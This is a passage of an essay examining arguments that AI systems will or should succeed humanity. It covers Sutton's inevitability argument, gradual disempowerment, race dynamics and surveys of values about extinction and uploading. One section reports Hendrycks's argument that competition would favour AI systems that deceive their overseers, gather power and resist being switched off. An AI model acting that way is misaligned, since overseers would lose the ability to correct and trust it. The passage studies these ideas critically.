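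Alexander expects merged humans to follow the same path, and thinks the period when cyborgs could beat AI alone will be over before anyone knows how to make them. Having a calculator implanted in the brain is not much better than holding one. To do more, engineers would have to rewire the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be clear whose brain it was. He predicts that a few eccentric rich people will merge anyway, long after AI systems have solved the technical problems, and that they will still be behind the machines, though by slightly less than everyone else.

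He also argues that people have never merged with their tools. Surgeons could implant swords in soldiers' arms, but nobody wants them to. His claim goes a little too far, because many people have pacemakers, and The Nation mentions cochlear implants and the electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease. But these devices replace something the body has lost, and Alexander's point holds up better for healthy people who want an advantage.

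The chess comparison may be too pessimistic. Everyone agrees about what counts as winning at chess, so a human partner can contribute only better moves. In most of life somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and a merged person could go on deciding that even if the machine part did everything else better. The grandmasters also had ordinary human brains, while an upload might think thousands of times faster than a human. But an AI that didn't have to consult or preserve a human part could still be faster and cheaper to run, so merged humans could set their own goals and still lose every contest with AI systems that had different ones.

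Merging would not be pointless even if AI systems without a human part could beat merged humans. Millions of people enjoy chess although a phone could beat any of them, and someone might want a better memory because they like remembering things. But these benefits would not achieve Altman's aim, which was to keep two species from fighting over dominance, because there would still be two sides. People would have to limit what the purely artificial systems could do, and if they could manage that, they would have much less reason to merge.

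### Living beside the merged

Merging might be a disaster for people who didn't choose it, even if it succeeded for those who did. Torres doubts that posthumans would keep people who were useless to them, and adds that they might also think they had ethical reasons not to. Torres cites remarks in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wondered whether humans are in some ways too sad to keep around. The Nation quotes Yudkowsky imagining that posthumans could clear people off the Earth and turn it into a park, and Kurzweil warning that anyone who refused to upgrade wouldn't be around for long to influence the debate. These remarks are brief and critics selected them all, so they are weak evidence of what either man would want done to people who refused.

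People can usually survive without being useful to others, as the retired do. The Amish have grown from a few thousand in 1900 to around 400,000 today while rejecting much of the technology of the far more powerful society around them, but they have had laws protecting their property and religion. Peoples whose land a stronger society wanted, and whose rights it ignored, have fared much worse. The fate of people who didn't merge with machines therefore seems to depend less on their usefulness than on what the merged people wanted and what restrained them.

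For coexistence to last, the merged, like any other powerful successor, would have to care at least a little about the weak and not want unlimited amounts of everything else. The unmerged would need secure rights to land, food and energy. They probably couldn't enforce these rights themselves, so they would have to rely on some of the merged to restrain the others. They would also need to be able to refuse to merge without starving. Hyperdimensional is enthusiastic about merging, but this is its greatest worry, and it doubts that markets alone would let people opt out. If every employer expected its staff to think as fast as people with implants, a carpenter could have the legal right to refuse one but be unable to pay her rent without it.

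The first people to merge might be better guardians of the unmerged than newly built AI systems, because they would have unmerged parents, children and friends, and would remember being slow and forgetful. But if they changed as much as Agar fears, those ties could weaken within a few decades, and beings born after the merger would have no memory of being unmerged. The unmerged would be safest if, before that happened, the protections were in law and some of the merged were committed to enforcing them.

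## Whether it would be a choice at all

The third premise of the charge is that the loss would be humanity's own doing. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, nobody would call it a failure of human values, and the same might be true if machines displaced people through a process that nobody controlled. Some people who look forward to AI successors reject this premise because they believe nobody can prevent succession.

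### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton has made the best-known argument of this kind. He has compared AI succeeding humans to humans succeeding earlier species. In a 2023 talk recorded for a conference in Shanghai, he said people should prepare for succession rather than fear it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable.

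1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI systems or to humans whom AI has augmented.

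None of these steps is a claim about what is good or bad. The first describes the present and assumes it will continue, and the other three are forecasts. The first step is true, but it may matter less than Sutton thinks, because governments can ban one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a treaty to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The second step seems likely, although engineers may build very capable systems without ever understanding how intelligence works.

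The third step depends on the first, since a world that could agree on a limit could stop there. People don't always build what they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. But superintelligence might make people rich or powerful, while a cloned baby would do that for hardly anyone. The fourth step doesn't always hold among humans, since the physicists who designed the atomic bomb didn't get to decide how to use it. The step is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to their forests.

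Sutton thought all four steps were sure to happen. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only 41%. His conclusion also doesn't imply that AI would replace people, since it would be true in a world where AI systems held most of the power and people lived comfortably.

Sutton makes his value judgements separately. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy one day. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for another talk, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as an inevitable step in the universe's development, and that people should then embrace it with pride. He also opposes centralised control of AI based on fear, and favours decentralised cooperation. This preference affects his forecast, because its first step assumes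 that nobody will be able to impose a limit on everyone, and he advises people not to try.

### A firm that keeps its managers

Dean Ball's example of a company with superfluous managers shows how Sutton's fourth step could happen without any machine seizing power. Suppose a committee at one shipping line approves every route and price on Mondays, while an AI system at another adjusts them every few minutes as storms form and fuel prices change. The first line loses customers. Its directors would much rather keep the committee, but they let an AI system set the prices, then choose the routes, then buy the ships, until the committee has nothing left to do.

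How quickly this happens depends on how much the committee costs. Suppose companies with human managers earn 10% a year, companies without them earn 12%, and both reinvest everything. If the companies without human managers start with 1% of the industry, they will need about 255 years to reach half. If they earn 30% instead, they will need less than 28. A government could cancel the smaller advantage with a modest tax on companies without human managers. Cancelling the larger one would require a very heavy tax, which companies might avoid by moving to another country.

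In the lecture text OpenAI published, Ball adds that markets might come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. He doesn't claim to know what would follow. Machines that held humans in high regard might share their wealth, a few people might keep extraordinary power, or everyone might lose power together. He warns that people could make wise decisions at every step and still end up with an outcome they dislike.

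Ball calls this expectation the silent consensus, and he rejects it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He argued that they have overestimated the pace. If someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is.

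This is some evidence that companies delegate more slowly than the theory implies, but it relies on predictions that Ball imagines people making. Jobs could also disappear late and quickly if most still include a few tasks that only a person can do and AI systems then learn those tasks. Ball conceded that he might be wrong, and said that if autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

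*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people's participation to thrive. A government funded by income tax needs healthy, educated and employed citizens. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, it could neglect schools for years without running short of money. Some governments funded by oil already depend very little on their taxpayers.

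Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop this even if they noticed it, because each institution's decline weakens the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would have more and more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the lobbying worked, the companies would become richer still. People could lose their influence, perhaps irreversibly, without any AI system plotting against them.

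Ownership may matter more than the argument implies. Retired people don't work, but politicians still court them, partly because they vote and have savings. If ordinary people owned large shares of the AI companies, they could keep some influence without working. But they would need governments to protect their property, and governments might have less and less reason to.

### Selection among machines

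*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) considers what kind of AI systems would end up with the power that people gave away. Natural selection requires variation, some way for traits to persist from one generation to the next, and traits that affect how widely their bearers spread, so it can happen without genes. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies will adapt them to different jobs, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

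Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its own system not to get caught. The second system has every option the first has, plus a few more, so it will often make more money, and other companies will copy the rival. Hendrycks expects the same competition to favour systems that deceive their overseers, gather power and avoid being switched off, and to do so quickly, because software can go through many generations in the time it takes to raise one child. Some developers might build systems that cared about people, but others could build less scrupulous systems that outcompeted them.

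This argument is weaker while people still decide which systems to copy. Wolves evolved by competition too, but people bred some of their descendants into dogs. The science fiction writer David Brin uses this comparison in a post, *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026). He thinks AI agents will evolve as predators unless people make them compete under well-defined incentives, which he credits with partly taming predation among humans. People would have to keep checking the systems, however, and Hendrycks expects companies to drop their checks after months or years without a mistake, because checking costs money.

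Hendrycks thinks people can change the outcome. He recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, constraining what the systems can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. His title therefore describes what he expects to happen if nobody intervenes, and Brin's proposal is one way to intervene.

Nick Bostrom had described where such selection might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). One possibility was the unconscious economy he returned to in *Superintelligence*. Another was a world whose inhabitants are conscious but never do anything that people now value. Humans dance, joke and make music partly because these activities once helped their ancestors reproduce, perhaps by displaying health and wit to possible mates. Among digital minds, a certificate from a testing company might display ability more efficiently than a song does. A mind that sang would then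 be wasting time that its competitors spent working, and minds that did nothing but dull, repetitive labour might come to dominate.

This could happen even if nearly every mind alive at the start loved music and went on singing, as long as the few that didn't care for it made more copies of themselves. Bostrom thought that only a world able to act as a single agent could reliably prevent this. He called such an agent a singleton, and said it might be a democratic world government or an overwhelmingly powerful machine. Sutton's argument starts from the claim that no such agent exists. Bostrom's remedy is also awkward for critics of handover, since the singleton could be an AI ruler.

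### Good people and a bad result

In these stories, people with decent values can produce a result that none of them wants because they fail to coordinate. Suppose the directors of two AI companies both care about humanity. Each director values the outcome at 10 if both companies pause, 6 if only their own company races, 2 if both race, and minus 10 if only the other company races, because a careless rival would then reach superintelligence first.

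Both directors would like to pause together. But a director who thinks there is a 70% chance that her rival will pause can expect 4 from pausing and 4.8 from racing, so she races. She should pause only if she thinks the chance is above 75%. If her rival reasons the same way and also races, each gets 2 instead of 10. The problem is worse with five rivals. If each were 90% likely to pause, and one company racing were enough to spoil the pause, the chance that all five would pause would be only about 59%.

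Better values wouldn't help these directors, because they already want the right outcome. They would stop if an inspector could confirm that the other companies had stopped. Another director might want to win, and prefer to race even if she were certain that everyone else would pause. An inspector would only confirm that she had no competition. It would take a penalty or a conscience to stop her, and it would be fair to say that her values had failed. The two kinds of director are hard to tell apart from outside, because both race.

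It is also unclear whether humanity would have done anything at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a group can lose control because its members can't come together to choose goals, even if no AI system gains control. The world's 8.3 billion people have never had a way to choose a goal for AI together. Humanity as a whole may therefore have no control over AI to lose, and it would be strange to blame it for a decision it had no means of making. But Chin and colleagues also point out that one group can be in control while another is not, so a few company directors might have a choice even if nobody else did.

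### Who could change the rules

Critics can reply that tolerating such a race is itself a moral failure. In a fishing village whose cod are disappearing, a fisherman who keeps fishing because everyone else does may have sound values. But if he votes against a catch limit, or tells his neighbours that limits never work when he knows they can, he shares responsibility for what happens to the cod. So it is fair to judge people in a race by what they do about its rules, as well as by whether they take part.

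Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate process would start by asking whether to build machines that can replace people at all, but the companies instead ask people how they would adjust the machines. Anthropic, for example, helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but decided itself what to do with their answers.

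Calling an AI future inevitable can also help to bring it about. The journalist Karen Hao argues in an interview with Brinkhof, *The boomer-doomer divide within OpenAI, explained by Karen Hao*, that AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers both spread the idea that it is inevitable. If investors, engineers and legislators believe that resistance is pointless, few of them will resist. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", as saying that betting on the machines' future has been the best predictor of success for decades. He adds that organisations end up speeding that future along, whatever they first set out to do. This supports the theory that competition drives the process, but it also suggests that some of the people who call the race unavoidable benefit greatly from it.

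The reply works better against some people than others. A senator who blocks a treaty bears far more responsibility than a nurse in Manila who has never heard of it. If tolerating the race is a failure of values, the failure belongs to the people who could have changed its rules, and critics would have to name those people instead of accusing humanity.

### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

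Some people even welcome the outcome. Ginevra Lily Davis writes in "The Silicon Man", an essay Teslo quotes, that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She suggests that creating successors might fulfil humanity's purpose and, like Musk, calls humans a bootloader.

This is mistaken as biology. Natural selection can't aim at anything in the future. It can explain human hands by the advantages they gave ancestors who climbed trees and made tools, but none of those ancestors had more children because they mined silicon. Davis may be speaking poetically, but then evolution is only a metaphor and can't be evidence that humans have this purpose.

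Even a real evolutionary trend wouldn't show what people should welcome. Evolution made human childbirth dangerous, but that doesn't mean midwives shouldn't make it safer. The biologist T. H. Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, argued in an 1893 lecture that moral progress depends on combating the process that produced us rather than imitating it. About 150 years earlier, David Hume had made the more general point that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be.

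Sutton's abstract has the same gap, since it moves directly from the claim that AI is inevitable to the conclusion that people should embrace it. He could add that people should embrace whatever they can't prevent, but a woman with an incurable illness may be wise to make peace with it without having any reason to be proud of it. He could say instead that each stage of the universe is better than the one before. That would support his conclusion, but opponents of replacement deny exactly this, and his four steps don't show it. He was more careful when he told Patel that it felt like a choice whether to be proud of AI systems as our offspring or horrified by them.

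Inevitability is also a poor reason for building AI faster. If succession will come whatever people do, helping it along is as pointless as resisting it. Anyone who works hard to bring it about must think that effort makes some difference, at least to when it comes or what form it takes. People who feel they can't change course may believe in destiny because it comforts them, but that isn't evidence that the belief is true.

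People make a similar mistake about more ordinary policy. At Davos in 2026, Amodei predicted that ideology would not survive the nature of AI, because job losses would lead everyone to recognise the need for measures such as wage insurance. Notes from the Circus' *The Post-Ideological Pose* objects that no fact about unemployment can settle whose interests a policy should serve. Amodei may be right that most voters will come to want wage insurance, but they would still have to decide who should pay for it.

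### The calls to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, several people building AI argued publicly against the race. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that Ball, an OpenAI executive, wanted to end it and have countries coordinate instead. He asked whether he should be jealous that another country would be faster to build machines it couldn't control either. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with its rivals. Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". President Trump, however, dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence and said his priority was keeping America's lead over China.

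In his November post rejecting handover, Alexandr Wang also asked the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a sceptical response from Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Teslo told *The New York Times* that some AI developers in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. The director who puts her rival's chance of pausing at 70% would say this, but so might someone who wanted to look responsible and keep going.

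OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is more specific. It proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, but the disadvantage and the uncertainty about competitors might keep it from doing so often.

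OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It has started to publish its progress on this measure, which is useful because the two directors needed a way to check on each other. But a model can become much better at many tasks through further training by reward, or through more time to reason, without getting better at predicting text. A company could also misreport its results, so its rivals would probably want inspectors as well.

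Governments could provide the inspectors. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create an agency to oversee the technology. Such a law would stop American companies from racing each other, but it would not bind China. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball prefers agreements and incentives because he fears that direct regulation would drive dangerous development underground. The article objects that his approach could give a few companies a monopoly. Any arrangement strong enough to stop the race would give somebody a good deal of power, so it should be designed carefully, and some people will oppose it for that reason.

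This weakens the claim that a slowdown can't happen, though it doesn't show that one will. Sutton's argument holds only if the few companies and governments able to build superintelligence never agree to stop. By November, leaders at three of those companies had said they were open to a slower or different course. If they are right that such a course is possible, they will find it harder to say later that nobody had a choice.

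## What surveys and experiments show about people's values

If the people building AI can choose where it leads, it matters what everyone else wants. The critics' first premise is that humans share certain values, or would on reflection. Torres goes further and asserts that practically nobody alive wants digital beings to take over. Psychologists have tested parts of these claims by asking people how bad human extinction would be, which changes would turn someone into a different person, and whether it is wrong to upload a mind.

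### How bad people think extinction would be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese people in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024 whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity died out in the next hundred years. Each time, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans said extinction would be bad, but they offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers. Some people who would have chosen "neither" may have picked "bad" instead.

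Only 42 people in Coleman's three surveys thought extinction would be good. Indifference was much more common, at 21% to 27% of each group. These percentages are approximate because the surveys used paid volunteers from online panels rather than random samples of either country.

The answers are also hard to apply to replacement. Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, whereas Shiller imagines the last humans growing old in comfort. Participants thought a painless extinction would be less bad than a painful one, but on average they still thought it bad. Two of the reasons they endorsed most strongly were that all human progress would be lost and that people have a duty to protect future generations. A defender of replacement could reply to the first that AI systems would carry on human science. The second depends on whether AI systems can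 count as those future generations.

How highly people prioritized preventing extinction depended heavily on how Coleman and colleagues asked. When the question was about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When other Americans ranked extinction risk among eight issues, they put it behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The first group may have meant only that extinction is very serious.

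### What a good future changes

Schubert and colleagues also tested Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter thought extinction was uniquely bad, since going from 80% to 100% adds far fewer deaths than going from none to 80% but ends humanity's future.

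Participants read different versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to think about the long term. In the last, if humanity survived, even after losing 80% of its people, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers tested all five versions on 1,251 British people and 855 Americans, and two of them on 196 Oxford students and on 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

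| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans killed | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Humans made sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Humans killed, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Humans killed, with a wonderful future if any survive | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

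The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Without prompting, most of the public did not find it uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think people were focusing on the victims. The higher figures for zebras and sterility fit that explanation, although the American figure for sterility was not clearly different from the 19% in the basic version. A single paragraph about a wonderful future raised the share from a minority to a large majority.

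The paragraph described a wonderful future for humans, so this result doesn't show that people would accept AI systems that made the future better, as a successionist might hope. The same version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version did not mention, and this may account for some of the change. To separate these possibilities, researchers could add a version in which humans die out and happy AI systems preserve human culture. If most people still found extinction uniquely bad, they would probably be attached to humans themselves. If the figure fell back to about 20%, it would seem that many of them had mainly wanted somebody to enjoy the future.

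The sterility version is the closest of the five to a gentle extinction, but it isn't very close. A catastrophe that leaves everyone sterile stops people who want children from having them, whereas Shiller would let anyone have a child.

### What people think makes someone the same person

Whether AI systems could count as humanity's heirs depends on what they would have to keep, and experiments on individual people offer a clue. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after an accident. Depending on the version, Jim recovers completely, can no longer recognise objects, forgets his past, stops wanting anything, or loses his conscience. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if nothing in his mind had changed, 3.7 if he had lost his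 memories, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

In a second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed one trait or memory, and rated how much each pill would change a person. On average, they said losing a moral trait would change a person by 61%, a personality trait by 52% and a memory by 39%. Their ratings varied widely between memories, with 53% for losing cherished memories of time with one's parents and 20% for forgetting how to ride a bicycle.

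If people judge humanity as they judge Jim, they would consider a successor with human morals but no record of human history a better heir than one with a perfect record but no conscience. That would count against Moravec's faith in the machines' memories of us. But participants in these experiments weren't judging a species, and people may not apply the same standard to one.

The results also pose a problem for anyone who hopes for a successor morally better than humans, because being better might make it seem less like a continuation of humanity. Among the pills that altered moral traits, the one that cured psychopathy changed people most, by 74%, while one that removed empathy changed them by 64%. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a research team's summary of its work, likewise says that moral change for better or worse disrupts identity more than memory loss does. People could still want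 an AI free of envy, greed and cruelty, like the machines Butler imagined, just as most parents would want a cure for a psychopathic son.

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that these experiments measure similarity rather than identity. Identical twins are very similar but are two different people, and a man who loses his conscience still owes his old debts. When participants said the patient was no longer Jim, they may have meant only that he was no longer like his old self.

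Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this by asking about duties. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. If neither patient's mind had changed, 18% said that neither was their loved one. This rose to 32% if both patients had lost their memories and 40% if both had lost their consciences. Participants then imagined having one dose of a cure. They were more likely to give it to neither patient if both had lost their consciences, which suggests that they felt less of the special duty people owe to those they love. But they may also have thought it dangerous to save someone who didn't care about hurting others, whoever he was.

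### Who approves of uploading

In a series of studies, Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues in Helsinki asked people to judge a scientist who uploads himself. In the story, tiny machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's functioning to a computer. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave versions of this story to 952 people in the United States and Finland. Readers of science fiction and people who feared death were more likely to approve of the scientist. People who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn him. In an experiment with 160 visitors to a Finnish library, it made no clear difference whether he moved his mind into a computer, an android, an artificial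 brain or a chimpanzee. The researchers concluded that people object to moving a mind at all, wherever it goes. But only about 40 people read each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

A later survey gives a better idea of how many people object. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, asked 1,007 people how much they approved of the scientist's decision, from 1 to 7. People who did not believe in an afterlife gave an average of 4.6, people who were unsure 4.2, and believers 3.9. These scores put the overall average at about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. Approval was slightly lower among people who felt their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things.

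These averages are evidence against any claim that uploading violates a value nearly everyone holds. But about two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious population would probably approve less. In the story, the scientist himself wakes up, but philosophers dispute whether he would. The story is also about only one man's decision about his own brain. Someone could approve of that and still be horrified if everyone did it, much as people can respect a monk's vow of celibacy without wanting everyone to take it.

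### What polls about superintelligence measure

Polls about AI usually ask whether companies should build it and how dangerous it is. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

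This result is good evidence that Americans don't want companies to race. It is much weaker evidence about their deeper values, because it groups people who would welcome safe superintelligence with people who would never accept it. Scott Alexander, who would let aligned AI govern, could give the same answer as Torres. Even a successionist might give that answer if she feared that a hurried company would build an unworthy successor.

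The best-known survey of AI researchers has a similar limitation. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them what they expected from advanced AI. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These forecasts don't show how many researchers would mind being replaced by something better. Samuel's anecdote about a contented researcher shows that some wouldn't mind, but not how many.

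Some evidence suggests that people who argue about AI risk mostly share the relevant values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. When guests disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity, they mostly differed over what would happen and why. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Values mattered more in disagreements about AI companions, because some guests doubted that friendship with a machine was worth having even if it made people less lonely.

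However, guests on a popular podcast have good reason not to say that extinction would be fine. The language models also had to infer about 43% of the guests' value judgements, because the guests didn't state them. The dispute over replacement may be more like the one about companions than the one about risk, because Faggella and Samuel could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a conscious machine is an acceptable substitute for a person.

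To test Torres's claim properly, pollsters would have to describe the alternatives in some detail. For replacement, they could specify that the successors are conscious and kind, that nobody dies early, and that anyone may have children. For handover, they would have to say whether voters could remove the AI. People who rejected both even on these terms would be expressing a value, whereas people who rejected "AI taking over" without these details might only be imagining armed robots.

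### Why people might believe it anyway

Both sides also try to explain their opponents' views. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist ideas can spread because they relieve distress. An engineer who builds AI for a living, and has read that it might kill everyone, wants to think of herself as a good person. She could resign, decide that the danger is small, or decide that careful people like her should build it first. Or she could come to believe that AI systems would be worthy successors, which would make her work heroic and the future good. If many people feel this tension, ideas that resolve it will spread whether or not they are true.

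Kulveit thinks such ideologies form from older ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, the fight against racism, the image of AI systems as children, and faith in progress. He expects the pressure to be greatest on people close to the development of powerful AI, and to grow as it approaches. Researchers could test this by following several thousand engineers for some years to see whether the most distressed were most likely to become successionists. Kulveit instead offers quotations from enthusiasts, which show that the ideas are circulating but not why they spread. His account also doesn't predict which comforting belief an engineer will choose, and he accepts that successionism is one of the less common choices.

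A defender of replacement can explain the critics' view in a similar way. Early humans who cared most about their own children and neighbours probably left more descendants than those who cared equally about everyone. People would therefore feel that their own kind mattered more even if it didn't. In 2012 the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used this kind of argument against partiality towards oneself and one's family. They thought impartial concern for everyone was less vulnerable to the argument, because evolution would not obviously have favoured such concern.

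Evolution explains concern for family better than concern for the species. It seems to have made people loyal to relatives and small groups, which often fought other humans. It is hard to explain in the same way why people care about a stranger's great-grandchildren on another continent. That concern may owe as much to religion, trade and argument as to evolution.

Supporters of uploading can cite the studies on it to argue that opponents are merely disgusted, and opponents can cite them to argue that supporters are merely afraid to die. Both arguments rely on correlations that nobody understands very well. In 2021 Laakasuo told PsyPost, for *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but had no idea why a mechanism for choosing mates should affect what people think of uploading.

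### What it takes to debunk a belief

In philosophy, a debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Suppose a mother loves her son so much that she would be sure he didn't rob a bank even if he had. Her confidence is then no evidence of his innocence. But he may still be innocent, and if a camera filmed him in another city at the time of the robbery, the court should acquit him.

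Kulveit accepts this limit. He says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous and argues against it separately in an appendix. One reader complained that he should have answered his opponents before analysing their psychology, and that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. People who fear AI can also see themselves as heroes, and their community rewards them for worrying, but that would not make the danger any less real.

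To cast doubt on a belief by explaining its origin, a critic would have to show that the explanation is true, not just plausible, and that the process would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. Evolution gave people eyes that usually detect tigers only when there are tigers, so an evolutionary origin alone is no reason to distrust what one sees. Such arguments are harder to assess for values, because philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that evolved beliefs could get right or wrong.

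Even then, she would have discredited only the people who had no other support for their belief. Shiller's case for replacement rests on premises about well-being and sacrifice, which aren't false just because a distressed engineer finds them comforting. Similarly, Scheffler's argument that the living need later generations doesn't depend on an instinct to prefer humans.

Someone who dismisses attachment to humans as a product of evolution also risks discrediting her own view. Evolution explains why people love their children, but it explains equally well why pain feels bad and pleasure feels good. The case for a trillion happy AI systems depends on pleasure really being good, so she has to explain why her belief in the value of pleasure should survive the same argument.

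### Whether people share these values

The first premise is most plausible if it means that most people now think human extinction would be bad. About two-thirds of respondents said so in both American and Chinese samples, and very few welcomed extinction. The surveys count against the stronger claim that nearly everyone thinks it would be bad, since roughly one person in four was indifferent. People are more divided about uploading, at least when a scientist chooses it for himself.

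People who share a value can still answer the same question differently. Two sisters might both care about human culture, but if only one thinks AI systems could continue it, their answers to a question about extinction would differ. To find out whether people share values, researchers would have to ask about the reasons behind their answers, as Coleman and colleagues began to do.

It is even harder to tell what people would think on reflection. Schubert and colleagues suspect that careful thought would lead more people to find extinction uniquely bad. In their public samples, people who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to hold this view. But those people may differ from the others in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that thinking harder would change anyone's mind.

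Coleman and colleagues came closer to testing this. They gave some Americans a 10 to 15 minute lesson on weighing the size of a risk against its probability, and told them to use it. The lesson did not change how much priority they gave to preventing extinction, whereas a paragraph about a wonderful future greatly changed a different kind of judgement. Neither the lesson nor the paragraph is much like spending a year on the best arguments of Shiller and Williams, discussing them with people who disagree, and then deciding.

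## What calling it a failure assumes

Even if researchers knew what everyone would value after a year of careful thought, critics would still have to explain what they mean by a failure of those values. They might mean that the outcome is bad by human values, that the successors don't share those values, that people didn't act on them, or that the values themselves were mistaken.

### One extinction, four verdicts

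In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander suggests that humans might die out in his optimistic future because sexbots are more fun than real relationships. Suppose that for two centuries people tell pollsters they want children and hope humanity will last, but spend their evenings with artificial companions who are always pleasant. The last human dies in 2350, leaving behind AI systems that are conscious, kind and curious. They keep the libraries open, argue about justice and miss the humans.

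Whether this outcome is bad by human values depends on which values matter most. Someone who cares mainly about happiness and art might be fairly content with it, unlike someone who wanted humanity itself to last. The successors share human values, since they are sorry that humans died out. But the people didn't act on their own values. They wanted children and could have had them, but kept putting it off. Nothing in the story suggests they were mistaken to want children.

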